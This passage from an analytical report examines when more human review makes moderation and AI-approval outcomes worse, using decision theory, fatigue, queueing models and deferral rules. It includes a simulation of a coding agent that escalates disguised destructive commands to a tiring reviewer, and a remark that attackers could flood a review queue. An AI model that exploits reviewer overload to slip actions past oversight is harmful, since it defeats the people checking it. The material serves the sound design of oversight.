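In the five-band example, reviewing all 7,000 items in band E does more harm than good. A theorem of decision theory says that a rational person who can look for free before deciding never expects to do worse by looking. So whenever more review makes outcomes worse, the situation must break one of the theorem's assumptions. What the platform should change depends on which assumption fails.

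### Why free information can't hurt a lone decision-maker

I. J. Good published the best-known proof in a three-page note in 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a gambler should prefer a probability based on everything she knows about a horse to one based only on its jockey, if each is correct given the evidence behind it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, through Leonard Savage's 1954 textbook and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

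Band B shows how the proof works. It contains 60 harmful and 240 harmless items, and the usual reviewer, with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, sorts them as follows:

| Reviewer's verdict | Harmful items | Harmless items | Loss if released | Loss if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | 54 | 12 | 5,400 | 240 |
| "Harmless" | 6 | 228 | 600 | 4,560 |
| Whole band | 60 | 240 | 6,000 | 4,800 |

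Without the verdicts, the platform has to treat the whole band the same way, and its best choice is to block everything, which loses 4,800. With the verdicts, it can choose the action with the smaller loss in each row, 240 and 600, for a total of 840. The total could not have exceeded 4,800, because the platform could still have blocked everything in both rows.

For the general case, let L(a, e) be the part of the expected loss from action a that comes from cases where the answer is e. Then:

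Σₑ minₐ L(a, e) ≤ minₐ Σₑ L(a, e)

On the left, the decision-maker picks the best action for each answer, while on the right she picks one action for all answers. She could also pick that same action every time on the left, so the left side can't be worse. The two sides are equal only if a single action is best whatever the answer, and then the information has no value but does no harm. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to taxation, where a government that picks the best regime for each state will do at least as well by its own measure as one that picks a single regime for the whole country.

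The same reasoning applies to budgets. A platform with a budget for 3,000 reviews could still do only 900. If the larger budget doesn't change anyone's behavior, it can't raise the lowest loss the platform can achieve. Any harm must then come from the number of items the platform actually escalates, or from a rule that it must use the whole budget.

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision. This is guaranteed if someone with the first source could imitate the second by randomly altering the first source's answers. Blackwell proved that when there are only two possible states, such as harmful and harmless, the first source is better for every decision only if such imitation is possible. We can use his result to tell which kinds of decline in a reviewer's accuracy are bad however serious each kind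 of mistake is.

Good's proof makes three assumptions that matter here. Looking must take no money, time or attention. It must not change anything that the decision's success depends on. And the person must interpret the answer correctly and then choose the best action. She won't do that if, for example, she treats an unreliable signal as reliable.

Ahmed and Salow argue that even a careful person can fail to benefit from looking. Suppose someone glancing at a clock with 60 unmarked positions can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three numbers are even. A glance would always make the wrong answer look more likely if she were betting on whether the number is odd or even, so she would do better to bet without looking, or not bet at all. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence works this way.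 A triage system avoids this version of the problem because its software records exactly which verdict it received.

### Binding verdicts

Binding verdicts violate the assumption that the decision-maker chooses the best action after hearing the answer. The table shows the daily loss from errors as the platform adds bands to the review queue, starting with the most valuable. These figures exclude reviewers' pay.

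| Reviews a day | Bands reviewed | Loss with binding verdicts | Loss if the platform may overrule verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 13,600 | 13,600 |
| 900 | B, C | 7,510 | 7,510 |
| 3,000 | A, B, C, D | 6,074 | 6,074 |
| 10,000 | All | 11,800 | 6,074 |

The whole difference in the last row comes from band E. The band contains 14 harmful items. The reviewer flags between 12 and 13 of them, but she also flags about 349 harmless items, so only about 3.5 percent of her flags are right. The platform should block an item only if its probability of being harmful exceeds 1/6, so it should release everything in band E, including the items she flagged. If it has to block the flagged items, it avoids a loss of 1,260 from releasing harmful items but adds 6,986 in losses from blocking harmless ones.

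In this example, loss is lowest at 3,000 reviews, assuming that accuracy stays the same. After that, each additional review adds about 0.8 to the loss, and by about 4,750 reviews the loss is back to its level at 900. Reviewing everything is still better than reviewing nothing, so a company that compared only those two options would conclude that more review is always good.

Reviews stop being worth their price much earlier, at 900 a day. Between 900 and 3,000, extra reviews still prevent more loss than they cause, but not enough to justify their price. If a platform has paid for 10,000 reviews and its managers require everyone to meet a quota, the larger budget raises the loss to 11,800.

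Binding verdicts can increase losses at both ends of the score range. With this reviewer, they reduce losses only for items with a 1.1 to 65.5 percent probability of being harmful. In a band where 80 percent of items were harmful, the platform would block everything by default, and each review would add 4.2 to the loss because the reviewer would mistakenly release too many harmful items.

The simplest remedy is to stop escalating items outside that range. The platform could also treat a flag in band E as a reason for a second look instead of an order to block. Better reviewers would help too, but their false-alarm rate would have to be much lower, below 0.9 percent, for binding reviews of band E to reduce losses.

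### Reviews that share one reviewer's attention

Escalating one item can make the verdict on another less reliable, because reviewers get tired and they may miss more when harmful items are rare. Good's proof doesn't include this effect, since in it looking at one thing doesn't make the person worse at looking at another.

Suppose the platform blocks band A automatically and reviews only B and C, for a daily loss of 7,510. If it also reviews the 2,000 items in band D and the reviewer's accuracy doesn't change, the loss falls to 6,234. But if her detection rate falls to 60 percent for everything in the queue, the loss rises to 10,014.

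Almost all the extra harm occurs in bands B and C. The reviewer now misses 27 more harmful items there, which adds 2,700 to the loss. Her reviews in band D reduce the loss by 196, so a manager who looked only at band D would think adding it had helped slightly.

At the original accuracy, reviewing band D avoids a loss of 1,276. The three bands together contain 126 harmful items, so each percentage point drop in detection adds 126 to the loss. Reviewing band D therefore increases the total loss if detection falls by more than about ten points, to below 80 percent.

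That calculation keeps the false-alarm rate at 5 percent. If a reviewer demands stronger evidence before she flags anything, both her false-alarm rate and her detection rate fall. The table compares several possible results of adding band D.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Daily loss | Change from reviewing only B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 6,234 | −1,276 |
| 80% | 5% | 7,494 | −16 |
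| 70% | 5% | 8,754 | +1,244 |
| 60% | 5% | 10,014 | +2,504 |
| 78% | 1.6% | 5,860 | −1,650 |
| 60% | 0.4% | 7,462 | −48 |

The last two rows show a reviewer who distinguishes harmful from harmless items as well as before but now needs stronger evidence to flag one. At a detection rate of 78 percent, the platform is better off than if she had not changed, because she wrongly blocks far fewer items in a queue that is mostly harmless. Even at 60 percent, adding band D does no harm overall.

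Blackwell's result explains the difference. A reviewer whose detection rate has dropped to 60 percent with no change in false alarms is worse for every purpose, because anyone could reproduce her verdicts by taking a fresh reviewer's, randomly discarding a third of the flags and adding a few flags at random. The stricter reviewer's verdicts can't be reproduced that way, so whether she is better or worse than the fresh reviewer depends on how bad each kind of error is and how rare harmful items are. A platform that learns only that detection has fallen therefore doesn't know whether it has passed the point where more escalation makes outcomes worse.

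The number of harmful items caught can also mislead. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that institutions respond only to the errors they detect. In the 70 percent row, the reviewer catches 88 harmful items a day, up from 81 before the platform added band D. A monthly report would show more harmful items caught, even though the total loss had risen by 1,244.

Naito treats the problem as one of capacity. If the items need more time in total than reviewers have, reviewers will have to skip some or check them less thoroughly. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis, but the effect of rushing can be large. The reviewer from the section on review time errs on 22 percent of items after one minute and on 7 percent after two and a half. If she spends 2,250 minutes on bands B and C, the daily loss is 7,564. If she has 2,900 minutes and must cover bands B, C and D at a minute each, the loss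 is 17,178, which is worse than having no reviewers. About half of that loss comes from the 432 harmless items in band D that she wrongly blocks.

Changing the order of the queue can avoid some of this harm. If detection declines because sessions are long, the platform can put bands B and C first and band D last. Even if detection is only 60 percent by the time reviewers reach band D, the loss is 7,314, slightly lower than without escalating band D. This doesn't work if reviewers hurry from the start because they can see how long the queue is, or if urgent items keep arriving throughout the day.

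The evidence on fatigue doesn't show whether a real platform would pass the break-even point. A decline like the one in English breast screening, about 4 percent over 100 cases, would leave detection at around 86 percent, and band D would still be worth adding. The drop among Anthropic's paid testers was much steeper. Moderators reviewing 2,900 posts as a team could resemble either group.

According to research that Naito cites, patent examiners searched less and granted more patents after promotions that reduced the hours allowed per application, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. This suggests that people become more lenient when they have less time for each case, though a promotion may change how an examiner works in other ways. The research doesn't show where more escalation starts to make outcomes worse, because a patent office can't leave applications undecided.

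### Checkers who rely on each other

Review can also change how other people behave. For instance, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) note in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that in games with a first-mover advantage, a player can be worse off if she sees her opponent's move before making her own. The opponent knows she will see the move and chooses it accordingly.

In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) objects that this compares the equilibria of two different games. He shows that if both situations are part of one larger game, a player who alone becomes better informed can't be worse off in equilibrium. For a triage system, this suggests that an extra check is most likely to make outcomes worse when other people know about it and can adjust.

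The formula for review time shows how checkers might adjust. Take an item with a 20 percent chance of containing an error, where an escaped error costs 100, a minute of checking costs 1 and κ, the rate at which checking finds errors, is 0.5. A lone checker who follows the logarithmic rule spends 4.6 minutes and leaves a 2 percent chance of an error. If the organisation adds a second checker who catches half of the remaining errors, an error that the first checker misses costs only 50 on average, so she stops after 3.2 minutes and leaves a 4 percent chance. The second checker brings that back down to 2 percent, so the second check saves the first checker 1.4 minutes but doesn't reduce the chance that an error escapes.

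If she overestimates her colleague, the result is worse than having no second check. Suppose she thinks he catches 80 percent of remaining errors when he catches half. She stops after 1.4 minutes, leaving a 10 percent chance of an error, and his check reduces that only to 5 percent. But if the organisation holds her responsible for every error she passes on, whether or not he catches it, she has no reason to stop early.

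Two laboratory experiments found a similar pattern. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's performance to be evaluated made fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' results combined, the team did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, each did about as well as a person working alone, and the two together did better than one person.

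People may also relax when the other checker is a machine. Talking Logistics' *“Social Loafing” in Human-Robot Teams* (2023) describes an experiment in which people searched circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had inspected the boards. On five occasions that the researchers compared, people working with the robot found an average of 3.3 defects and people working alone found 4.2. Both groups looked at almost the entire board, took their time and rated their effort as high, so those working with the robot may not have noticed that they were searching less attentively.

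Reviewers in a triage system are in a similar position, since they see items after a classifier has scored them. But the robot had presented its boards as inspected, whereas a classifier escalates items because it can't settle them. Reviewers who know this may be less inclined to relax.

A second checker can miss a larger share of problems than the first, even if she tries just as hard. *The Two-Inspector Problem* describes the "fault rate effect" in factories, where inspectors detect a smaller share of defects at each successive stage of reinspection. The first inspector removes many of the defects, so they are rarer when the second inspects, and she may miss more for that reason rather than because she trusts her colleague. The paper models inspectors as too reluctant to report defects and looks for the best incentives for each.

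Hospitals require nurses to double-check some medications. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) summarises a study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses complied with the rule more than 90 percent of the time, but only 1 percent of administrations had an independent second check. Where double-checking was mandatory, it had no significant association with medication errors. With compliance that high, there were few unchecked cases to compare, so the study can't rule out a benefit. But it shows that a rule requiring two checks may produce very few independent ones. In separate focus groups, intensive-care nurses said that second checkers were hard to find and that routine made them complacent.

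None of these studies measured whether total harm rose as an organisation escalated more items. The monitoring experiment comes closest to showing how an extra check can be wasted, but its team did no worse than a person working alone. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that a second check can fail to help than that it makes outcomes worse.

### A simulated turning point

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated what happens when a coding agent asks its user to approve more and more actions. Of 125 possible actions, Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. To make the set difficult, Turan included disguised commands that delete files and harmless commands that look alarming, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages.

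Fixed rules scored the clear cases from 0 to 100 for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Any action at or above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. Her reliability r, the probability that she stops a dangerous action, depends only on ℓ, the number of actions she has reviewed so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, she catches every dangerous action among the first 25 actions she sees. Her chance of catching one then falls to 90 percent at the 30th action, 50 percent at the 50th and 20 percent from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the escalation threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the system never escalated them or because the reviewer approved them.

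| Capacity C | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three capacities, escalating everything let through 13 to 17 percentage points more of the dangerous actions than the best threshold did. It was still better than escalating nothing, which would have let all of them through.

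The turning point depends on the order of the actions. In Turan's formula, a review can reduce the reliability only of the reviews that come after it. Adding an action at the end of the queue never does harm, because even an exhausted reviewer has a 20 percent chance of stopping it if it is dangerous. Escalation does harm when safe actions use up her attention before a dangerous one arrives. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, the formula would give 61, 52 and 36 percent for full escalation. Turan's figures are somewhat higher, which suggests the dangerous actions tended to come late.

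If the reviewer saw all 83 dangerous actions first, full escalation would let through only 52, 37 and 14 percent of them. These rates are lower than those for the best threshold, so a good ordering would remove the reason to escalate less. But nobody knows beforehand which actions are dangerous, and an agent often needs an answer about one action before it can propose the next.

Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from FALCON, the system with simulated reviewers described earlier. Turan's simulation has no human subjects. Its reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers during a break, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most planted commands even early in a session. Turan therefore treats the shares of dangerous actions let through as lower bounds and claims only that the curve has a turning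 point.

The labels are also uncertain, because they are one author's judgements. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the roles of three different reviewers. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The model labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer but only 45 as the "cautious" one. The majority verdict matched Turan's label 74 percent of the time. Using the pragmatic reviewer's labels would reduce the number of dangerous actions by more than half, and the best threshold could well be different.

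The table counts every dangerous action equally, though elsewhere in the paper Turan assigns a loss of 50 to letting through an action that should be blocked and 5 to letting through one that needs approval. It also leaves out any harm from refusing a safe action. So the best share to escalate might change if the simulation minimised expected loss, as in the five-band example. The simulation shows that a turning point can exist under plausible assumptions, but a company shouldn't take 64 percent as a target. Turan proposes a study of real reviewers to measure how quickly their reliability falls.

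### How to test for a turning point

A platform can test whether binding verdicts do harm without changing its whole workload. It could send a random 1,000 items from band E to reviewers and have a careful second group check the flags. At the usual error rates, about 50 flags would be wrong and perhaps two would be right. If fewer than one in six flags in a band are right, the platform should stop acting on that band's flags automatically.

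To find out whether reviews interfere with each other, the platform has to vary the whole day's queue, not just randomly choose which items in band D get a review. If detection had fallen to 60 percent, the reviewed items in band D would still look better than the unreviewed ones, by about 0.1 per item. That comparison would miss the much larger losses in bands B and C, because the same tired reviewers handled all of those items.

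The platform could instead try 900, 1,900 and 2,900 reviews a day, with the same staff and hours. All three volumes would include bands B and C. The 1,900 volume would add the higher-scoring half of band D, and the 2,900 volume would add all of it. Reviewers may need time to get used to a queue where harmful items are rarer, so each volume should run for several days in a row, perhaps with the first day left out of the analysis. The platform should repeat these blocks in random order so that a news event or holiday doesn't always fall on the same volume.

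For a similar test of code reviewers, Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends deciding in advance how to assign reviewers to conditions, whether anyone will see the same item twice, how to balance the order of conditions, which defects count, and what difference would be large enough to change the policy. Here, that difference might be a daily loss of 500.

The outcome to compare is the total expected loss from all 10,000 items, including those nobody reviewed. The platform can measure the detection rate by seeding harmful items, provided they match the mix of harmful items in the three bands. To measure the false-alarm rate, it can have a second group check every flag. With 2,900 reviews a day, a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate adds 555 to the expected loss, more than four times as much as a one-point drop in the detection rate. Ten days of checked flags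 would measure the false-alarm rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

With 200 harmful seeds at each volume and ten days of checked flags, the difference in daily loss between 900 and 2,900 reviews would have a margin of error of about 660. That is small enough to detect the platform's gain of 1,276 if accuracy stayed the same. The real margin would be wider, because verdicts from the same reviewer on the same day tend to be similar. The analysis should therefore compare whole days or blocks instead of treating every item as independent.

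The platform also needs a good estimate of the share of items in band D that are harmful. If the share were 1.5 instead of 1.8 percent, reviewing the band at full accuracy would avoid a loss of only 730 instead of 1,276. The platform can get that estimate by having people with plenty of time check a random sample of unreviewed items.

The exact turning point may be impossible to find, but this often doesn't matter. Suppose the detection rate falls by half a percentage point for every 100 reviews beyond 900. The loss would be lowest at about 1,950 reviews a day, but only 98 lower than at 900. A test with a margin of several hundred couldn't detect that difference, and the extra 1,050 reviews would cost 2,100. If the platform can't tell which of two volumes has the lower loss, it should choose the smaller volume. If 2,900 reviews are clearly better than 900, the platform can test higher volumes,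 and if they are clearly worse, it can test volumes in between.

A test that lasts a few weeks may miss the effect on first checkers, who need time to learn that somebody will check their work again. To measure that effect, the platform should randomly assign whole teams to work with or without a second check. It should insert known errors before the first check and record how many the first checker finds and how many get past both checkers. It could also give members of some teams individual feedback, which prevented people from relying on their partners in the monitoring experiment.

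Some failures are too rare and serious for any local test to produce enough of them, as Jarmak points out about decisions to let agents act without approval. The platform can still use seeds to measure whether reviewers recognise such failures. Test results apply only to the classifier, reviewers and mix of items in the test. After a major change to any of these, the platform should retest at least the current volume and a smaller one.

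## Adjust escalation as the queue grows

So far, we have compared a day's escalations with a day's reviews, ignoring when items arrive. On that basis, a platform that has paid for 1,000 reviews and needs 900 for bands B and C should use the last 100 on band A, where they avoid a loss of 160. But reviewers who are idle at ten in the morning can't save that time for a rush at six, so items may have to wait even if the team has enough time over the whole day.

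### What a daily average hides

Suppose a review team works around the clock like a single reviewer who can finish 1,000 items a day. Escalated items arrive at random moments, and some take longer than others. In the simplest textbook model of such a queue, the mean time from escalation to verdict is 1/(μ − λ) days, where λ is the average number of escalations a day and μ is the team's daily capacity, here 1,000.

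| Escalations a day | Capacity used | Mean time to a verdict | Mean number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 2.9 minutes | 1 |
| 900 | 90% | 14.4 minutes | 9 |
| 950 | 95% | 28.8 minutes | 19 |
| 990 | 99% | 2.4 hours | 99 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 24 hours | 999 |

Going from 900 to 990 escalations adds 10 percent to the work and makes the wait ten times as long. At 1,000 escalations, demand equals capacity on average, and the queue grows without limit because the team never makes up for idle time. The last column follows from Little's law: the mean number of items in the system equals the number arriving per day times the mean number of days each one spends there.

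Bands B and C together make up 900 items a day. Adding 90 items a day from band A would avoid a loss of 144 a day, but on average 90 more items would be in the system at any time. Suppose each item loses 7 per day of waiting, which is about right if the loss a review could prevent builds up evenly over one day, since the average review in bands B and C prevents a loss of 6.8. The daily loss from waiting would then rise from 63 to 693, so using the spare capacity would leave the platform about 490 a day worse off.

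Predictable peaks have a similar effect. If the 900 items all arrive at a steady rate between noon and midnight, reviewers finish 500 of them by midnight and need another 9.6 hours for the other 400. The average wait is 4.8 hours, although the team has 100 more review slots a day than it needs. Lykouris and Weng give an extreme example in which all the posts arrive early and all the reviewers work late. Nobody reviews any of the posts while people are still viewing them, even though total capacity looks ample.

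### The price of joining the queue

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) calculates the penalty for adding one more item to the queue. In its setup, a language model answers queries, and the system either accepts each answer or defers the query to experts. Time passes in rounds. In the simplest version, the experts finish one item per round with probability μ, and every item in the queue adds a penalty of c per round.

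Suppose b items are waiting and no more arrive. The next one takes 1/μ rounds on average, during which the queue costs cb/μ. The one after that costs c(b − 1)/μ, and so on, so clearing the whole queue costs:

(c/μ)(b + (b − 1) + … + 1) = c·b(b + 1)/(2μ)

With c = 1 and μ = 0.5, clearing one item costs 2, clearing ten costs 110 and clearing eleven costs 132. The first item therefore adds 2 and the eleventh adds 22.

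If reviewers take items in order, the 22 rounds are only the eleventh item's own wait. When more items keep arriving, the eleventh item also keeps the queue one item longer until reviewers next empty it, which delays everything that joins in the meantime. Suppose an average of 0.4 new items join per round. The queue then shrinks by only 0.1 items per round, so emptying a queue of eleven takes about 110 rounds instead of 22. The eleventh item therefore adds about 110 rounds of waiting in total, about 88 of which fall on items that arrive later.

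The rule for deferral follows from comparing two totals. If the system accepts an answer that is right with probability h, and an error costs c_e, it pays an expected c_e(1 − h) now plus all future costs with the current queue. If it defers the query, it pays a review cost c_exp now plus all future costs with a longer queue. It should therefore defer when:

c_e(1 − h) > c_exp + the expected increase in future costs from one more item in the queue

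Saketos and colleagues call the right-hand side the marginal cost of deferral. They prove that it never falls as the backlog grows, so the system should defer only less reliable answers as more items wait. Their experiments set the cost of an error at 1, a review at 0.25 and each round of waiting at 0.03. The experts finish an item in 35 percent of rounds, and the queue can hold eight items. In the last round, when no more queries will arrive, the rule defers any answer with less than a 69 percent chance of being right if the queue is empty, but only those with less than a 9 percent chance if seven items are waiting.

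The experts in this model never err. If reviewers can make mistakes, the left-hand side should be the value of a review. The right-hand side plays the same role as the shadow price under a fixed budget, but it can change from minute to minute.

Adjusting escalation to the queue lets the platform use its spare capacity better. If each item in the system still adds a loss of 7 per day, the platform does best to escalate band A items only when fewer than 13 items are in the system. Reviewers then see about 57 percent of band A, and the mean number of items in the system rises from 9 to 13. The extra reviews avoid a loss of about 90 a day and the extra waiting adds about 28, so the platform gains a little over 60 a day. Band C remains worth escalating until about 50 items are in the system, which would almost never happen on an ordinary day.

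In simulations using mathematical and medical questions, Saketos and colleagues compared algorithms that took the queue into account with algorithms that ignored it. The queue-aware algorithms generally did much better when experts were slow enough for a queue to form. The researchers used real answers from language models but simulated the experts.

The threshold applies to the real chance that an answer is right, which can differ from the model's confidence. When one model gave the same answer to a medical question 20 times out of 20, it was right only 79 percent of the time. On those questions, a policy that treated the share of matching answers as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best algorithm that learned the true accuracy from reviews.

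### When the classifier becomes less reliable

In Wang and Rachev's model, both the queue and the classifier's reliability change over time. The system's state consists of q, the number of items waiting or under review, and θ, the classifier's current level of reliability. At random times, θ switches between a normal level and one or more worse levels.

The score s measures the risk that the classifier is wrong. Letting the classifier decide costs c_auto(s, θ), and escalating costs a fee c_h. The queue costs h(q) per minute, and each additional item adds at least as much to that as the one before. If V(q, θ) is the lowest expected future cost from a given state, the system should escalate when:

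c_auto(s, θ) ≥ c_h + V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)

This is the same comparison as before. Because errors are worse when s is higher, each combination of backlog and reliability has one threshold, which software can look up when an item arrives.

The escalation threshold rises with the backlog, so a busy team receives only the riskier items. When automatic decisions become less reliable, each one carries more risk, which is a reason to escalate more. But if the problem is likely to last, many more items will soon need a reviewer, so there is also a case for keeping places in the queue free for them.

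In Wang and Rachev's simulation, an automatic decision carries a loss of 50s² in the normal state and 100s² in the bad one. If the loss from an escalation, including its effect on the queue, is 5 in both states, the escalation threshold for s falls from 0.32 in the normal state to 0.22 in the bad one. If the escalation loss rises to 8 in the bad state, the threshold falls only to 0.28. If it more than doubles, the threshold rises, and the platform should escalate fewer items even though its classifier has become worse.

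They also ask when a platform can be safe and keep its queue under control. Suppose a safety policy requires a person to check every item above a certain risk, and the team can review six items per minute. If ten items arrive per minute, people might have to check four of them when the classifier is in its normal state and nine when it is in the bad state. If it is in the bad state 20 percent of the time, people must check an average of five items per minute. The queue grows by three items per minute during a bad spell, but reviewers catch up afterwards.

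If bad spells last three times as long, the classifier is in the bad state 43 percent of the time and the average rises to 6.1. No threshold can then help. Either the queue grows without limit or the platform lets the classifier decide items that its policy reserves for people. To avoid both, the platform has to hire more reviewers, accept fewer items or change the policy.

### What those results depend on

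Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers are always right, however long the queue. Under that assumption, escalating more items while the classifier is unreliable always prevents more errors, and the only drawbacks are the fee and the delay. With real reviewers, the long queues during those periods could lower accuracy so much that the extra escalation does more harm than good, as could happen when the platform added band D. Their stability result has the same weakness, because they count an item as safe once it enters the queue, even if a reviewer would miss the problem or take hours to reach it.

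The model also assumes that the platform knows immediately when reliability changes. In practice, the platform has to detect the change, for instance from reviewers' verdicts, and until then it keeps using the wrong threshold.

Their proof that the threshold rises with the backlog has a gap. It requires the future cost V to be convex, meaning that each additional item in the queue adds at least as much cost as the one before. They argue that the result is convex because the best policy takes the lower of two convex functions, but the lower of two convex functions isn't always convex. The conclusion is still believable because Saketos and colleagues carefully prove the same pattern step by step for a similar model.

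The claim that the threshold falls when the classifier gets worse is less well supported. The proof assumes that the smallest increase in the loss from an error, across all scores, is at least as large as the biggest increase in the value of a place in the queue. The model determines that value, so nobody can check the assumption before solving the model. In Wang and Rachev's simulation, an error on an item with a score of zero causes no loss in either state, so the smallest increase is zero. The assumption then holds only if a worse classifier never makes a place in the queue more valuable, although they explain why it might. The threshold can still fall when the assumption fails, and it does fall in the policy they plot.

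Their numerical comparison looks impressive but is hard to trust:

| Policy | Average cost | Average queue |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 |
| Adjusts to the queue only | 27.00 | 5.78 |
| Adjusts to the queue and reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 |

Wang and Rachev partly blame massive queues for the fixed threshold's poor result, but the average queue under that threshold was only 0.22 items. At the stated review speed, a queue that short means reviewers saw less than 3 percent of the items, because the threshold was much too high. With the paper's own costs and arrival rates, the standard queueing formula gives a cost of about 22.6 per minute for a fixed threshold of 0.29, which is less than the cost of the supposedly optimal policy. The paper also says that five reviewers who each handle 1.2 items per minute have a total capacity of 7.5 items per minute, when the correct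 figure is 6.

The reported saving of 55 percent is therefore weak evidence of how much adjusting to the queue helps. Even if the other figures are right, also adjusting to the classifier's reliability saves only another 3.5 percent.

### Which items to admit and which to review first

To decide which posts join the queue, Lykouris and Weng's platform groups them into types. For type k, r_k is the expected harm per period if the platform makes the better of its two provisional decisions, leaving the post up or taking it down. If people view such posts for ℓ_k periods, never reviewing one costs r_kℓ_k. The platform admits a post to the queue if:

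β·r_k·ℓ_k ≥ Q_k

Q_k is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and β sets how long the queues may become. For example, with β = 0.05, a lifetime of 400 periods and an expected harm of 0.5 per period, the platform admits a post if no more than ten others of its type are waiting. The platform doesn't need to forecast arrivals or staffing, because the queue length reflects how busy reviewers are.

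When a reviewer is free, the platform multiplies each post type's queue length by its review speed and picks the type with the highest result. The reviewer then opens the oldest post of that type. Harm affects this choice indirectly, because it helps determine how long each queue can become. If up to 20 threats but only five insults may wait, and both take equally long to review, a reviewer works on threats until the threat queue is no longer than the insult queue.

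Lykouris and Weng use an example to show why a platform needs such a limit. One post arrives per period, and a reviewer finishes one every two periods on average, so she could review half of them in time. If the platform sends her every post, the queue keeps growing. Eventually she opens only posts that people have stopped viewing, and the platform does no better than if it had no reviewer.

They also simulated a platform with nine reviewers on duty 80 percent of the time and two on duty the rest of the time. Their rule performed nearly as well as a benchmark with no waiting, whether posts lasted 50 periods or 500. They compared it with five policies that ignored the queue, including one that adjusted to the expected number of posts and reviewers. These policies generally fell further behind as posts lasted longer. Knowing the staff schedule therefore doesn't replace tracking the actual queue.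 However, reviewers in this model, as in the other two, never make mistakes.

A platform that knows how quickly each waiting post does harm can use those rates directly to set the review order. Suppose one post does harm of 3 per hour and takes ten minutes to review, while another does harm of 1 per hour and takes two minutes. By the time both reviews are finished, total harm is 0.70 if the more harmful post goes first and 0.63 if the quicker one does. The quicker post should go first because its hourly harm is higher relative to its review time.

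Reviewing the least valuable items last also keeps them from delaying the rest. If reviewers set aside a band A item whenever one from B or C arrives, items in bands B and C still take 14.4 minutes on average, even when the platform adds 90 band A items a day. Those 90 items then wait an average of one day, so many of their reviews may come too late to help.

Reviewers can also respond to a long queue by spending less time on each item. In *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (2013), Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun studied someone who runs a series of imperfect tests on each customer while others wait. She should keep testing only while her estimate is in an uncertain middle range, and that range narrows as the queue grows.

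Whether shorter reviews make sense depends on how much they achieve. In the earlier example, a one-minute review in band B achieved 60 percent as much as a review of two and a half minutes, so a reviewer should switch to one-minute reviews when many band B items are waiting. In band C, a one-minute review achieves nothing, so the platform should send the reviewer fewer of those items rather than ask her to rush.

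### When the queue is full

Whatever thresholds a platform sets, it needs a plan for items that reviewers can't reach. It can release them, block them or hold them until a reviewer is available. Saketos and colleagues' system accepts the language model's answer when the queue is full, much as Facebook left some users' reports without human review.

Using the same action for everything can cause large losses. The table shows the losses in bands B and C under three plans if no reviewers are available for a day.

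| Plan | Loss in band B | Loss in band C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 6,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Block everything | 4,800 | 11,400 | 16,200 |
| Block B and release C | 4,800 | 3,000 | 7,800 |

The best plan is to follow the decision the platform would have made without reviewers. Blocking everything more than doubles the loss here because 95 percent of the items in band C are harmless.

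If a band B item arrives when the queue is full of band C items, the platform should remove a C item to make room and let the classifier decide the removed item. At the usual values of 13.2 and 3.55, this swap avoids an additional loss of 9.65. Lykouris and Weng's separate limits for each type also prevent a flood of minor cases from shutting out serious ones. This protection matters more if the platform releases items that don't fit, because attackers could deliberately fill the queue before posting something harmful.

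Holding an item makes sense when a mistake would be hard to undo and a delay does little damage. A bank can cancel a payment it is holding, but may never recover one it has sent. If each hour of delay costs 1 and a review would avoid a loss of 6, the bank should hold the payment only if it expects a verdict within six hours. Holding a new social media post effectively blocks it for a while. This protects readers if the post is a threat, but a flood warning may be useless by the time a reviewer approves it.

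If items keep arriving faster than people can review them, holding everything makes the queue longer. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, study organisations in which a person must approve AI-generated work before its release. Part of their solution is to limit how many tasks enter each stage, so that finished work doesn't pile up in front of reviewers. They also consider having a language model check the work first and send apparent mistakes back for revision. This helps when human reviewers are the bottleneck, but it can reduce output when the AI systems producing the work are the bottleneck, because those systems spend time redoing work that was already correct.

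A coding agent that waits for its user to answer each permission request before continuing can't build up such a queue by itself. But requests can accumulate if the agent continues with other tasks or the user runs several agents at once, so the user needs a limit on how many can wait before the agents pause.

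## Choose between a better classifier and more reviewers

When more items need review than people can handle, a platform can hire more reviewers or pay for a better classifier that leaves fewer doubtful items. How much it gains from hiring reviewers depends on how good its classifier already is, and vice versa.

### The same upgrade at different staffing levels

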